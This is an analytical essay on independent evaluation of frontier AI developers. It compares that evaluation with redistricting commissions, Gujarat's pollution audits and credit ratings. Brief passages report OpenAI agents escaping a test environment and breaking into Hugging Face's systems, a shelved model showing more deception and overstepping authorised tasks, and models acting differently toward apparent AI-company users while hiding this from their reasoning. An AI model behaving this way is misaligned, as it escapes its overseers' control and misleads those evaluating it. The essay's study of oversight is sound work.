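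We can follow these decisions one at a time in an evaluation from autumn 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, sent staff to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company whose models help to build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than expected. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

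### Deciding to hold an evaluation

Outside evaluations typically happen when a developer agrees to one or commissions one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, for example, chose to let METR in. All four authors work with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a bigger role for evaluators, but the developers' own safety policies support their claim. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", according to wording collected in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

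In September 2026, developers began to promise more. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down. He also gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). Researchers call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

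Amodei argued that outsiders need this access to check whether a company follows the safety practices it publishes. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. That support commits neither company to anything. Amodei called Anthropic's commitment unilateral, which means it doesn't lapse if rivals do nothing, but also that Anthropic could end it without asking anyone.

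### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella supports embedded assessments.

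The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for building technical controls |
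| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic internal rules for those controls into force, and try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and wait years for the first report without breaking its commitment. Nor is there a penalty for missing the deadlines it does set, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A redistricting commission that misses its deadline usually loses control of the map to a court or another body, so its members have a reason to finish. A company that misses the accord's deadlines might be embarrassed, but it keeps every power it had.

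Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board gets real powers, choosing its members will raise the same questions as choosing redistricting commissioners.

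### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture for its first permanent team of evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into earlier that year.

The largest arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This includes trying to break the models' safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

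Under Anthropic's test for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The test covers the most obvious conflicts, but Anthropic applies it to evaluators it has picked itself. In Arizona, by contrast, the legislature's leaders could challenge nominees for the redistricting commission in court, and judges decided who was eligible.

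The test also permits less obvious financial interests. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, since Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. But Accenture also gains when its clients trust AI models, whether or not it depends on Anthropic.

A developer that wanted a more distant evaluator would have few to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they already hire. They cite other researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often know each other and think alike about AI's risks. An evaluator who has no obligation to a developer may still share its outlook, just as a redistricting commissioner may share the outlook of a party.

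### People who change sides

Staff also move between developers and the bodies that study or regulate them. A small sample comes from the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law. Two of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the report, to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to OpenAI. A third contributor, Michael Chen, left the University of Oxford for the California Office of Emergency Services.

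The report's other contributors included Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Sophie Williams of GovAI, a research organisation. Williams is also the second author of the study by Charnock and colleagues, which advises developers and evaluators on how to deal with each other, so one person can help shape both the law and the industry's practice.

These moves show that the same people can advise on the rules for developers and later work for one. They aren't evidence that anyone slanted a recommendation to get a job, and 18 people are too few to measure how common such moves are. California bars its redistricting commissioners from paid work for legislators for five years because the hope of a job could affect their decisions.

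Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a cooling-off period into AI evaluators' contracts to protect developers' trade secrets, since it would stop an evaluator from taking one company's secrets straight to a rival. To guard against capture, the period would also have to stop evaluators from joining a company they had just assessed, and whether it did would depend on the wording.

### Paying for the work

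METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. It accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for the use of their models, and used most of them to analyse data. Free tokens could be worth a lot in a data-heavy project, but they are less likely to sway an evaluator than a fee that pays its salaries.

Refusing payment doesn't solve the problem for the whole field. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between evaluators that a developer pays and those it invites without pay. Payment creates a conflict of interest. An unpaid invitation avoids this but gives organisations no financial incentive to do the work, and the developer may still restrict what they report. Many evaluators also struggle to find the money and staff they need.

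METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people. If Anthropic and Accenture spend their money evenly, each will invest about $200 million a year. Organisations that developers fund could therefore end up doing most evaluation because they can afford to do more of it.

Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and several researchers have proposed pooling developers' money and letting someone else distribute it. For now, even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer's permission to come back. This gives the developer some of the leverage that a legislature has over a commission whose budget it controls.

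### What evaluators may see, and for how long

Embedded assessments are new, and the first ones were small. The table shows the two early assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe, followed by METR's autumn assessment.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
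| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Subject | Part of the system for monitoring AI agents inside the company | How OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face's systems | How much AI was speeding up research |
| Main limits | Covered only some of the monitoring systems | No chance to question the model involved, and no direct access to important infrastructure data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

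In the March pilot assessment, the evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. This is good evidence that even one outsider working for three weeks can find things a company has missed. It provides little evidence about the parts of the company that the evaluator didn't examine.

The OpenAI assessment dealt with a more serious event, in which OpenAI's internal models escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised another company's systems. The evaluators had so much material and so few people that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues attribute the assessment's narrow scope to its purpose, which was to investigate one incident. But a developer has most to fear from an outsider after an incident, and these evaluators could not question the model they were investigating.

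By the autumn, access at Anthropic was much wider. The company gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace and let them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also read a private version of the risk report Anthropic had published in August.

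Some assessments don't need evaluators on site. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This let METR compare the companies, which a team embedded in one of them can't do. Neither Google nor Meta has yet hosted one of the embedded assessments in the table.

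More access alone doesn't always help auditors. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. Auditors "need access to people, primarily", he says. The fifteen interviews may therefore have been more useful than a lot of extra data.

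But Chiodo also worries that auditors who work in a company's offices and socialise with its staff will make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither had evidence of this happening at Anthropic, which had announced its plan only days earlier. But the danger grows with time, and Anthropic has promised permanent access.

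Short assessments have the opposite weakness. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded results on very tight schedules, which leaves evaluators unable to reach confident conclusions. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators who are always present can wait for answers that might not arrive during a six-day assessment. At present, the developer sets the schedule for both short and continuous assessments.

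### Who may redact the findings

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic's embedded evaluators could publish their findings. The company could still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, described this as publication without a company veto.

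METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

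Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has merit, because Anthropic's rivals would like to know how it makes progress, and someone who wants the whole industry to slow down has grounds for not telling them. But the same reason protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. Edwards had warned in September that "redactions are going to be a political and commercial question."

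To limit the damage from the redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. It added that some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers know roughly what is missing, so they can judge how far they are relying on METR's word, but they can't check its reasoning. METR could not turn to a court like the one that made Michigan's redistricting commission release most of the legal memos it had withheld.

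Redaction isn't always this heavy. For the four-company exercise in February and March, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The subject matter probably explains some of the difference, because figures on research speed are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

### Disagreements in public

Anthropic's August risk report shows why the private evidence matters. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been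 more informative than "less than two". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the versions.

The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's doubt. Readers learned of that doubt only because an outsider had seen both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

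METR had also criticised Anthropic before getting permanent access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent part of the company's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and concluded that it was little evidence of the overall level of risk.

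These reviews are the best evidence against the idea that METR has been captured. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have kept quiet about both disagreements, and Anthropic invited METR to stay after the first. But the evidence covers only one evaluator, one developer and the disagreements that became public. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings are already threatening the independence of embedded evaluations.

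### Acting on the result

METR's criticism was not binding because METR has only an advisory role. Anthropic describes this arrangement positively, saying that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability and that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility".

Charnock and colleagues list three places evaluators could take an unresolved concern: a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, and the government. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance. Under the accord, the six companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That committee will review compliance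 with the accord, and its members will still be directors of the company.

Developers do sometimes act against their own commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, confirmed that it had not met the standard.

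Shelving a finished model is costly, so doing so is real evidence that in-house judgement can stop a release. Outsiders tend to get only this kind of evidence, because when a company decides that a worrying result is acceptable and goes ahead, the public may never hear that there was a decision to make. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have relaxed any of these steps. Iowa's legislature has similarly accepted most of the maps its civil servants drew while keeping the power to reject them, and its record doesn't show how it would act under more pressure.

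Amodei has argued for a stronger check than this, writing in June that the government should be legally able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic's later draft of a federal bill would allow government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many of the problems that evaluators find, such as a gap in a company's monitoring, would fall well short of that.

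### What the law requires

Some states have begun to regulate evaluators. Most of the new laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that a public or accrediting body has approved to check AI systems against set criteria. This body, called the designation body, also reviews their work. The table draws on the summaries by Kalkar and colleagues and, for Illinois and the European Union, by Charnock and colleagues. A dash marks a point those summaries leave open.

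| Measure | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who selects the evaluators? | Who pays? | Independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | The developer | The developer, which must "retain" the auditor | "Competent" and "financially independent" of frontier developers |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency approves IVOs | — | Applicants must show independence, expertise and documented methods |
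| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | — | — | — |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No | The state approves up to five IVOs for a pilot | — | — |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year | A federal centre for AI standards licenses IVOs | — | — |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | — | — |
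| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, for companies that sign it | The developer must ensure that evaluations happen | — | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires developers to have an outside audit, and it has them hire the auditor themselves. Much will depend on what the law means by "financially independent". Developers will pay every auditor under the law, so the phrase can't forbid such payment. It could mean that the auditor owns no shares in the company, or that no single developer provides too much of the auditor's income. The second requirement would be much harder to meet while there are so few large developers to work for.

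Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than an audit of a model's safety. The requirements include publishing a safety framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework might pass.

California, by contrast, will check evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one. Having a public body that approves evaluators makes it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant as an independent judge, but the developer can still look for the most lenient approved organisation, or use none. Arizona's redistricting commission also starts with an approved list, but leaders of both parties pick four of the five members from it.

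Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting those an IVO has verified use this as supporting evidence if they are sued. The incentive could bring in developers who would otherwise stay away, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable to them, so the choice of IVO matters more.

Other states are further behind. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license IVOs and withdraw the licence of any that lost its independence from the AI industry. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs are worth having.

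The federal proposals would cover more developers and have them evaluated more often. Licensing would give a government body some control over who counts as an evaluator, though it wouldn't determine which evaluator gets a particular job. The Great American AI Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it harder for a developer to silence a critic by suing, but it would also protect an evaluator that carelessly missed a danger. Michigan's redistricting commission had no such protection, so Detroit voters could sue and get their unlawful districts redrawn.

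Both the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would override some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER AI Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that Anthropic's draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would replace. Depending on its final wording, a federal law could remove Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

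In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that federal law require both audits and embedded evaluators, which would turn a promise that Anthropic can withdraw into a duty it shares with its competitors. As of October, Congress had passed neither of the two federal proposals in the table, so in most cases a developer could end an embedded assessment just by ceasing to issue the badges.

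## How far does the comparison hold?

The comparison holds well for the conflict of interest and less well for the remedies. Legislators and AI developers both have a stake in a decision that ought to be impartial. But commissions benefit from things that AI evaluation lacks, such as a rival party looking for faults and public data to check the result against.

### What matches

Drawing maps and testing AI models share a conflict of interest, and both are technical tasks that give the experts who do the work plenty of room to steer it. Michigan's 13 commissioners drew an unlawful map by following their experts' racial targets, and a company director or state official who reads an AI evaluation depends on experts in much the same way.

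The public can't easily check whether a district map is fair or an AI model is safe. A district's shape reveals little about a map's bias, and a model that seems harmless in everyday use may still be able to help a skilled attacker. Specialists can check a map, though, because the map, the census figures and past election results are all public. Outside specialists have much less information about AI models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in deeper audits.

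### What differs

| | Redistricting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the independent body does | Draws the map | Judges a model that the developer built |
| Who watches the interested party | A rival party of similar strength | Nobody with similar resources and access |
| Yardstick | Simulated maps | No agreed standard |
| Who holds the evidence | The public | The developer |
| How long a result lasts | Usually ten years | Sometimes only days or weeks |
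| Who can serve | Most voters without a conflict of interest | A small group of specialists, many with ties to developers |

A citizen commission takes map-drawing away from politicians, whereas an evaluator leaves the developer in charge of the product. An evaluator is therefore more like a court that reviews a map. Ohio's Supreme Court rejected the state commission's maps five times and still couldn't put a lawful one in place.

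An evaluator with the power to block a model would have an easier job than a redistricting commission. A state must have some map by election day, but nobody needs a new model by a fixed date. If an evaluator blocked a release, customers would keep using the previous model, and no court or backup commission would have to produce a substitute. An unused map harms nobody, but blocking a model's release wouldn't always remove the danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI system can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

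Redistricting also has two organised parties with the money and the motive to search each other's proposals for tricks. Party leaders strike applicants they find suspicious, and the losing side often sues. Cain argues that vetting commissioners more carefully will never end this suspicion, because politicians judge a map by its effects, however neutral the commissioners seem. The suspicion causes lawsuits and deadlock, but also gives the public a lot of free scrutiny.

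Developers compete, but they don't scrutinise each other in this way. A company might gain from exposing a rival's unsafe model, but it can't see the rival's internal tests. Both companies may prefer evaluations to be quick, cheap and private, much as two parties may prefer a map that protects all their incumbents. Campaign groups try to speak for the people a dangerous model could harm, but they have far less money than the developers and no right to see the evidence.

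The standard for judging maps took a long time to develop. The US Supreme Court decided in 1986 that judges could hear complaints of partisan gerrymandering. By Cain's account, it still had no workable test for them in 2012. The Court gave up on finding one in 2019, but researchers can compare a map with simulated ones.

Nobody can produce thousands of neutral AI models for a similar comparison. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Kalkar and colleagues write that state and federal lawmakers have not yet settled the criteria that IVOs would apply. Without an agreed standard, an evaluator who went easy on a developer could defend almost any verdict as reasonable.

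Unlike a map, a model may also change depending on who examines it. In August 2026, Transluce reported giving frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but users who appeared to work for AI companies got more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning behind them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. This makes the behaviour harder to detect. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample models in situations that don't look like tests. Steinhardt replies that studying ordinary use doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

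Evaluators also depend on the developer for evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an AI audit could provide. At the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Redistricting can also involve hidden dealings, as Washington's hotel negotiations showed, but the finished map always becomes public.

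A late correction may also be less useful for AI than for redistricting. A federal court struck down Michigan's Detroit districts two years after the commission adopted them, when most of the decade's elections were still to come. Customers may have stopped using an AI model two years after its audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined.

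A body that worked at the pace of a redistricting commission would often report on an outdated model. Frequent evaluations also have an advantage, because an evaluator who issues several reports a year soon has a record of judgment that others can check. Redistricting commissioners can't build up much of a record, since a commission draws its maps once a decade, usually with new members each time.

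Finally, citizen commissions can exclude politicians and their associates because most voters are still eligible and the commission can hire experts to draw the lines. An AI evaluator must have the expertise itself. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role and can't audit work that none of its members understands. Many people with these skills have worked for developers or closely with them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, but a ten-year ban like California's would probably exclude many of the best candidates.

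### Can the government be the neutral party?

Since developers have no equal opponent, the government could take that role on the public's behalf. It can pass laws and compel companies to hand over evidence, and voters can remove its leaders. But the government also buys AI, and its military and political aims may conflict with judging a model fairly, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

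US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed a two-year deal with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

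The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next:

1. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never have a veto over it.
2. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.
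3. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.
4. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

The Pentagon held that the president and the military decide how to use lawful weapons and tools. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By this account, the dispute was about who decides. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if a crucial supplier reserves control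 over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It objected that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, so a rule allowing anything lawful would be too loose. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had broken the law he used to make the designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

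Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 25 September, that court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

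The Pentagon had a point that voters never chose Anthropic to set limits on the military. Anthropic had a point too, because a customer who wants fewer restrictions isn't a neutral judge of whether they are needed. Neither would be a good sole judge of how safe a model is.

Government staff had earlier assessed Anthropic and found no problem. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk before March 2026. The only memo justifying the label was four pages long and came after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Iowa's legislature can similarly override the neutral staff who draft its maps.

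The government may also be tempted to overlook a model's faults when it badly wants to use the model. The California court found that the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract right after it punished Anthropic, and that the government was still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

This dispute was about contract terms, not a safety evaluation, and it involved the Pentagon rather than the Commerce Department, which would license evaluators under one of the federal bills. But Trump's order applied to every federal agency, regardless of its own experience with Claude, and a president could put similar pressure on an agency that licensed evaluators. Courts might not offer much protection. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision, partly because it was reluctant to override national security judgements during a war.

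The states that set up citizen commissions faced a similar problem, since the politicians who controlled the government had a stake in the district maps. These states backed the commissions with legal authority and money but gave officeholders little say over who served on them. The government could support AI evaluation in the same way, without judging the models itself.

### The Gujarat experiment

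Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when companies stop doing this.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors already needed the regulator's approval, which they had to renew every two years and could lose by filing false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

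These safeguards didn't work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

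1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced repeat checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

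Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the two systems. The table shows the share of readings for suspended particles in the air that fell just within the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| Readings just within the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
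| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. A reading just below the limit kept a factory out of trouble and was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

Across all pollutants, the repeat checks under the old system found 55.7% of readings within the limit, and the auditors reported 28.8 percentage points more than that. The new system reduced this excess by 23.4 points:

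28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 points

That is a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. False reporting continued, but at a much lower level.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories they hadn't chosen and whose owners didn't pay them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

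### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a modest fall compared with the usual variation between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant.

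The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports changed behaviour where factories expected a serious penalty. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

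Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per factory, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They followed the system for only two years, and warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the new system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The 2015 rules also require someone to double-check auditors' work. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that air and water pollution fell by 28% in the experiment, which is more definite than the mixed results in the article.

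### Credit ratings and company audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, which later collapsed in value. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the agencies' commercial interests affected their ratings.

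Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one rating agency that both rated CDOs, which are bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that borrowers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

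These studies didn't randomly assign companies to agencies, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they point the same way. The rating industry also gives reason to doubt that a few prestigious evaluators would stay honest to protect their reputations. A handful of well-known agencies dominated the market, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that this wasn't enough to keep quality reliably high without regulation.

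In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. This made it harder for borrowers to withhold a fee until they got a good rating, but they still chose the agency.

Company audits went through a similar reform after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while also earning large consulting fees from Enron. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private non-profit that decides who may audit publicly traded companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act and later rules also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. A similar restriction on AI evaluators would raise questions about Accenture, which also sells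 consulting.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. They describe the reforms Congress chose but don't measure how well those reforms worked.

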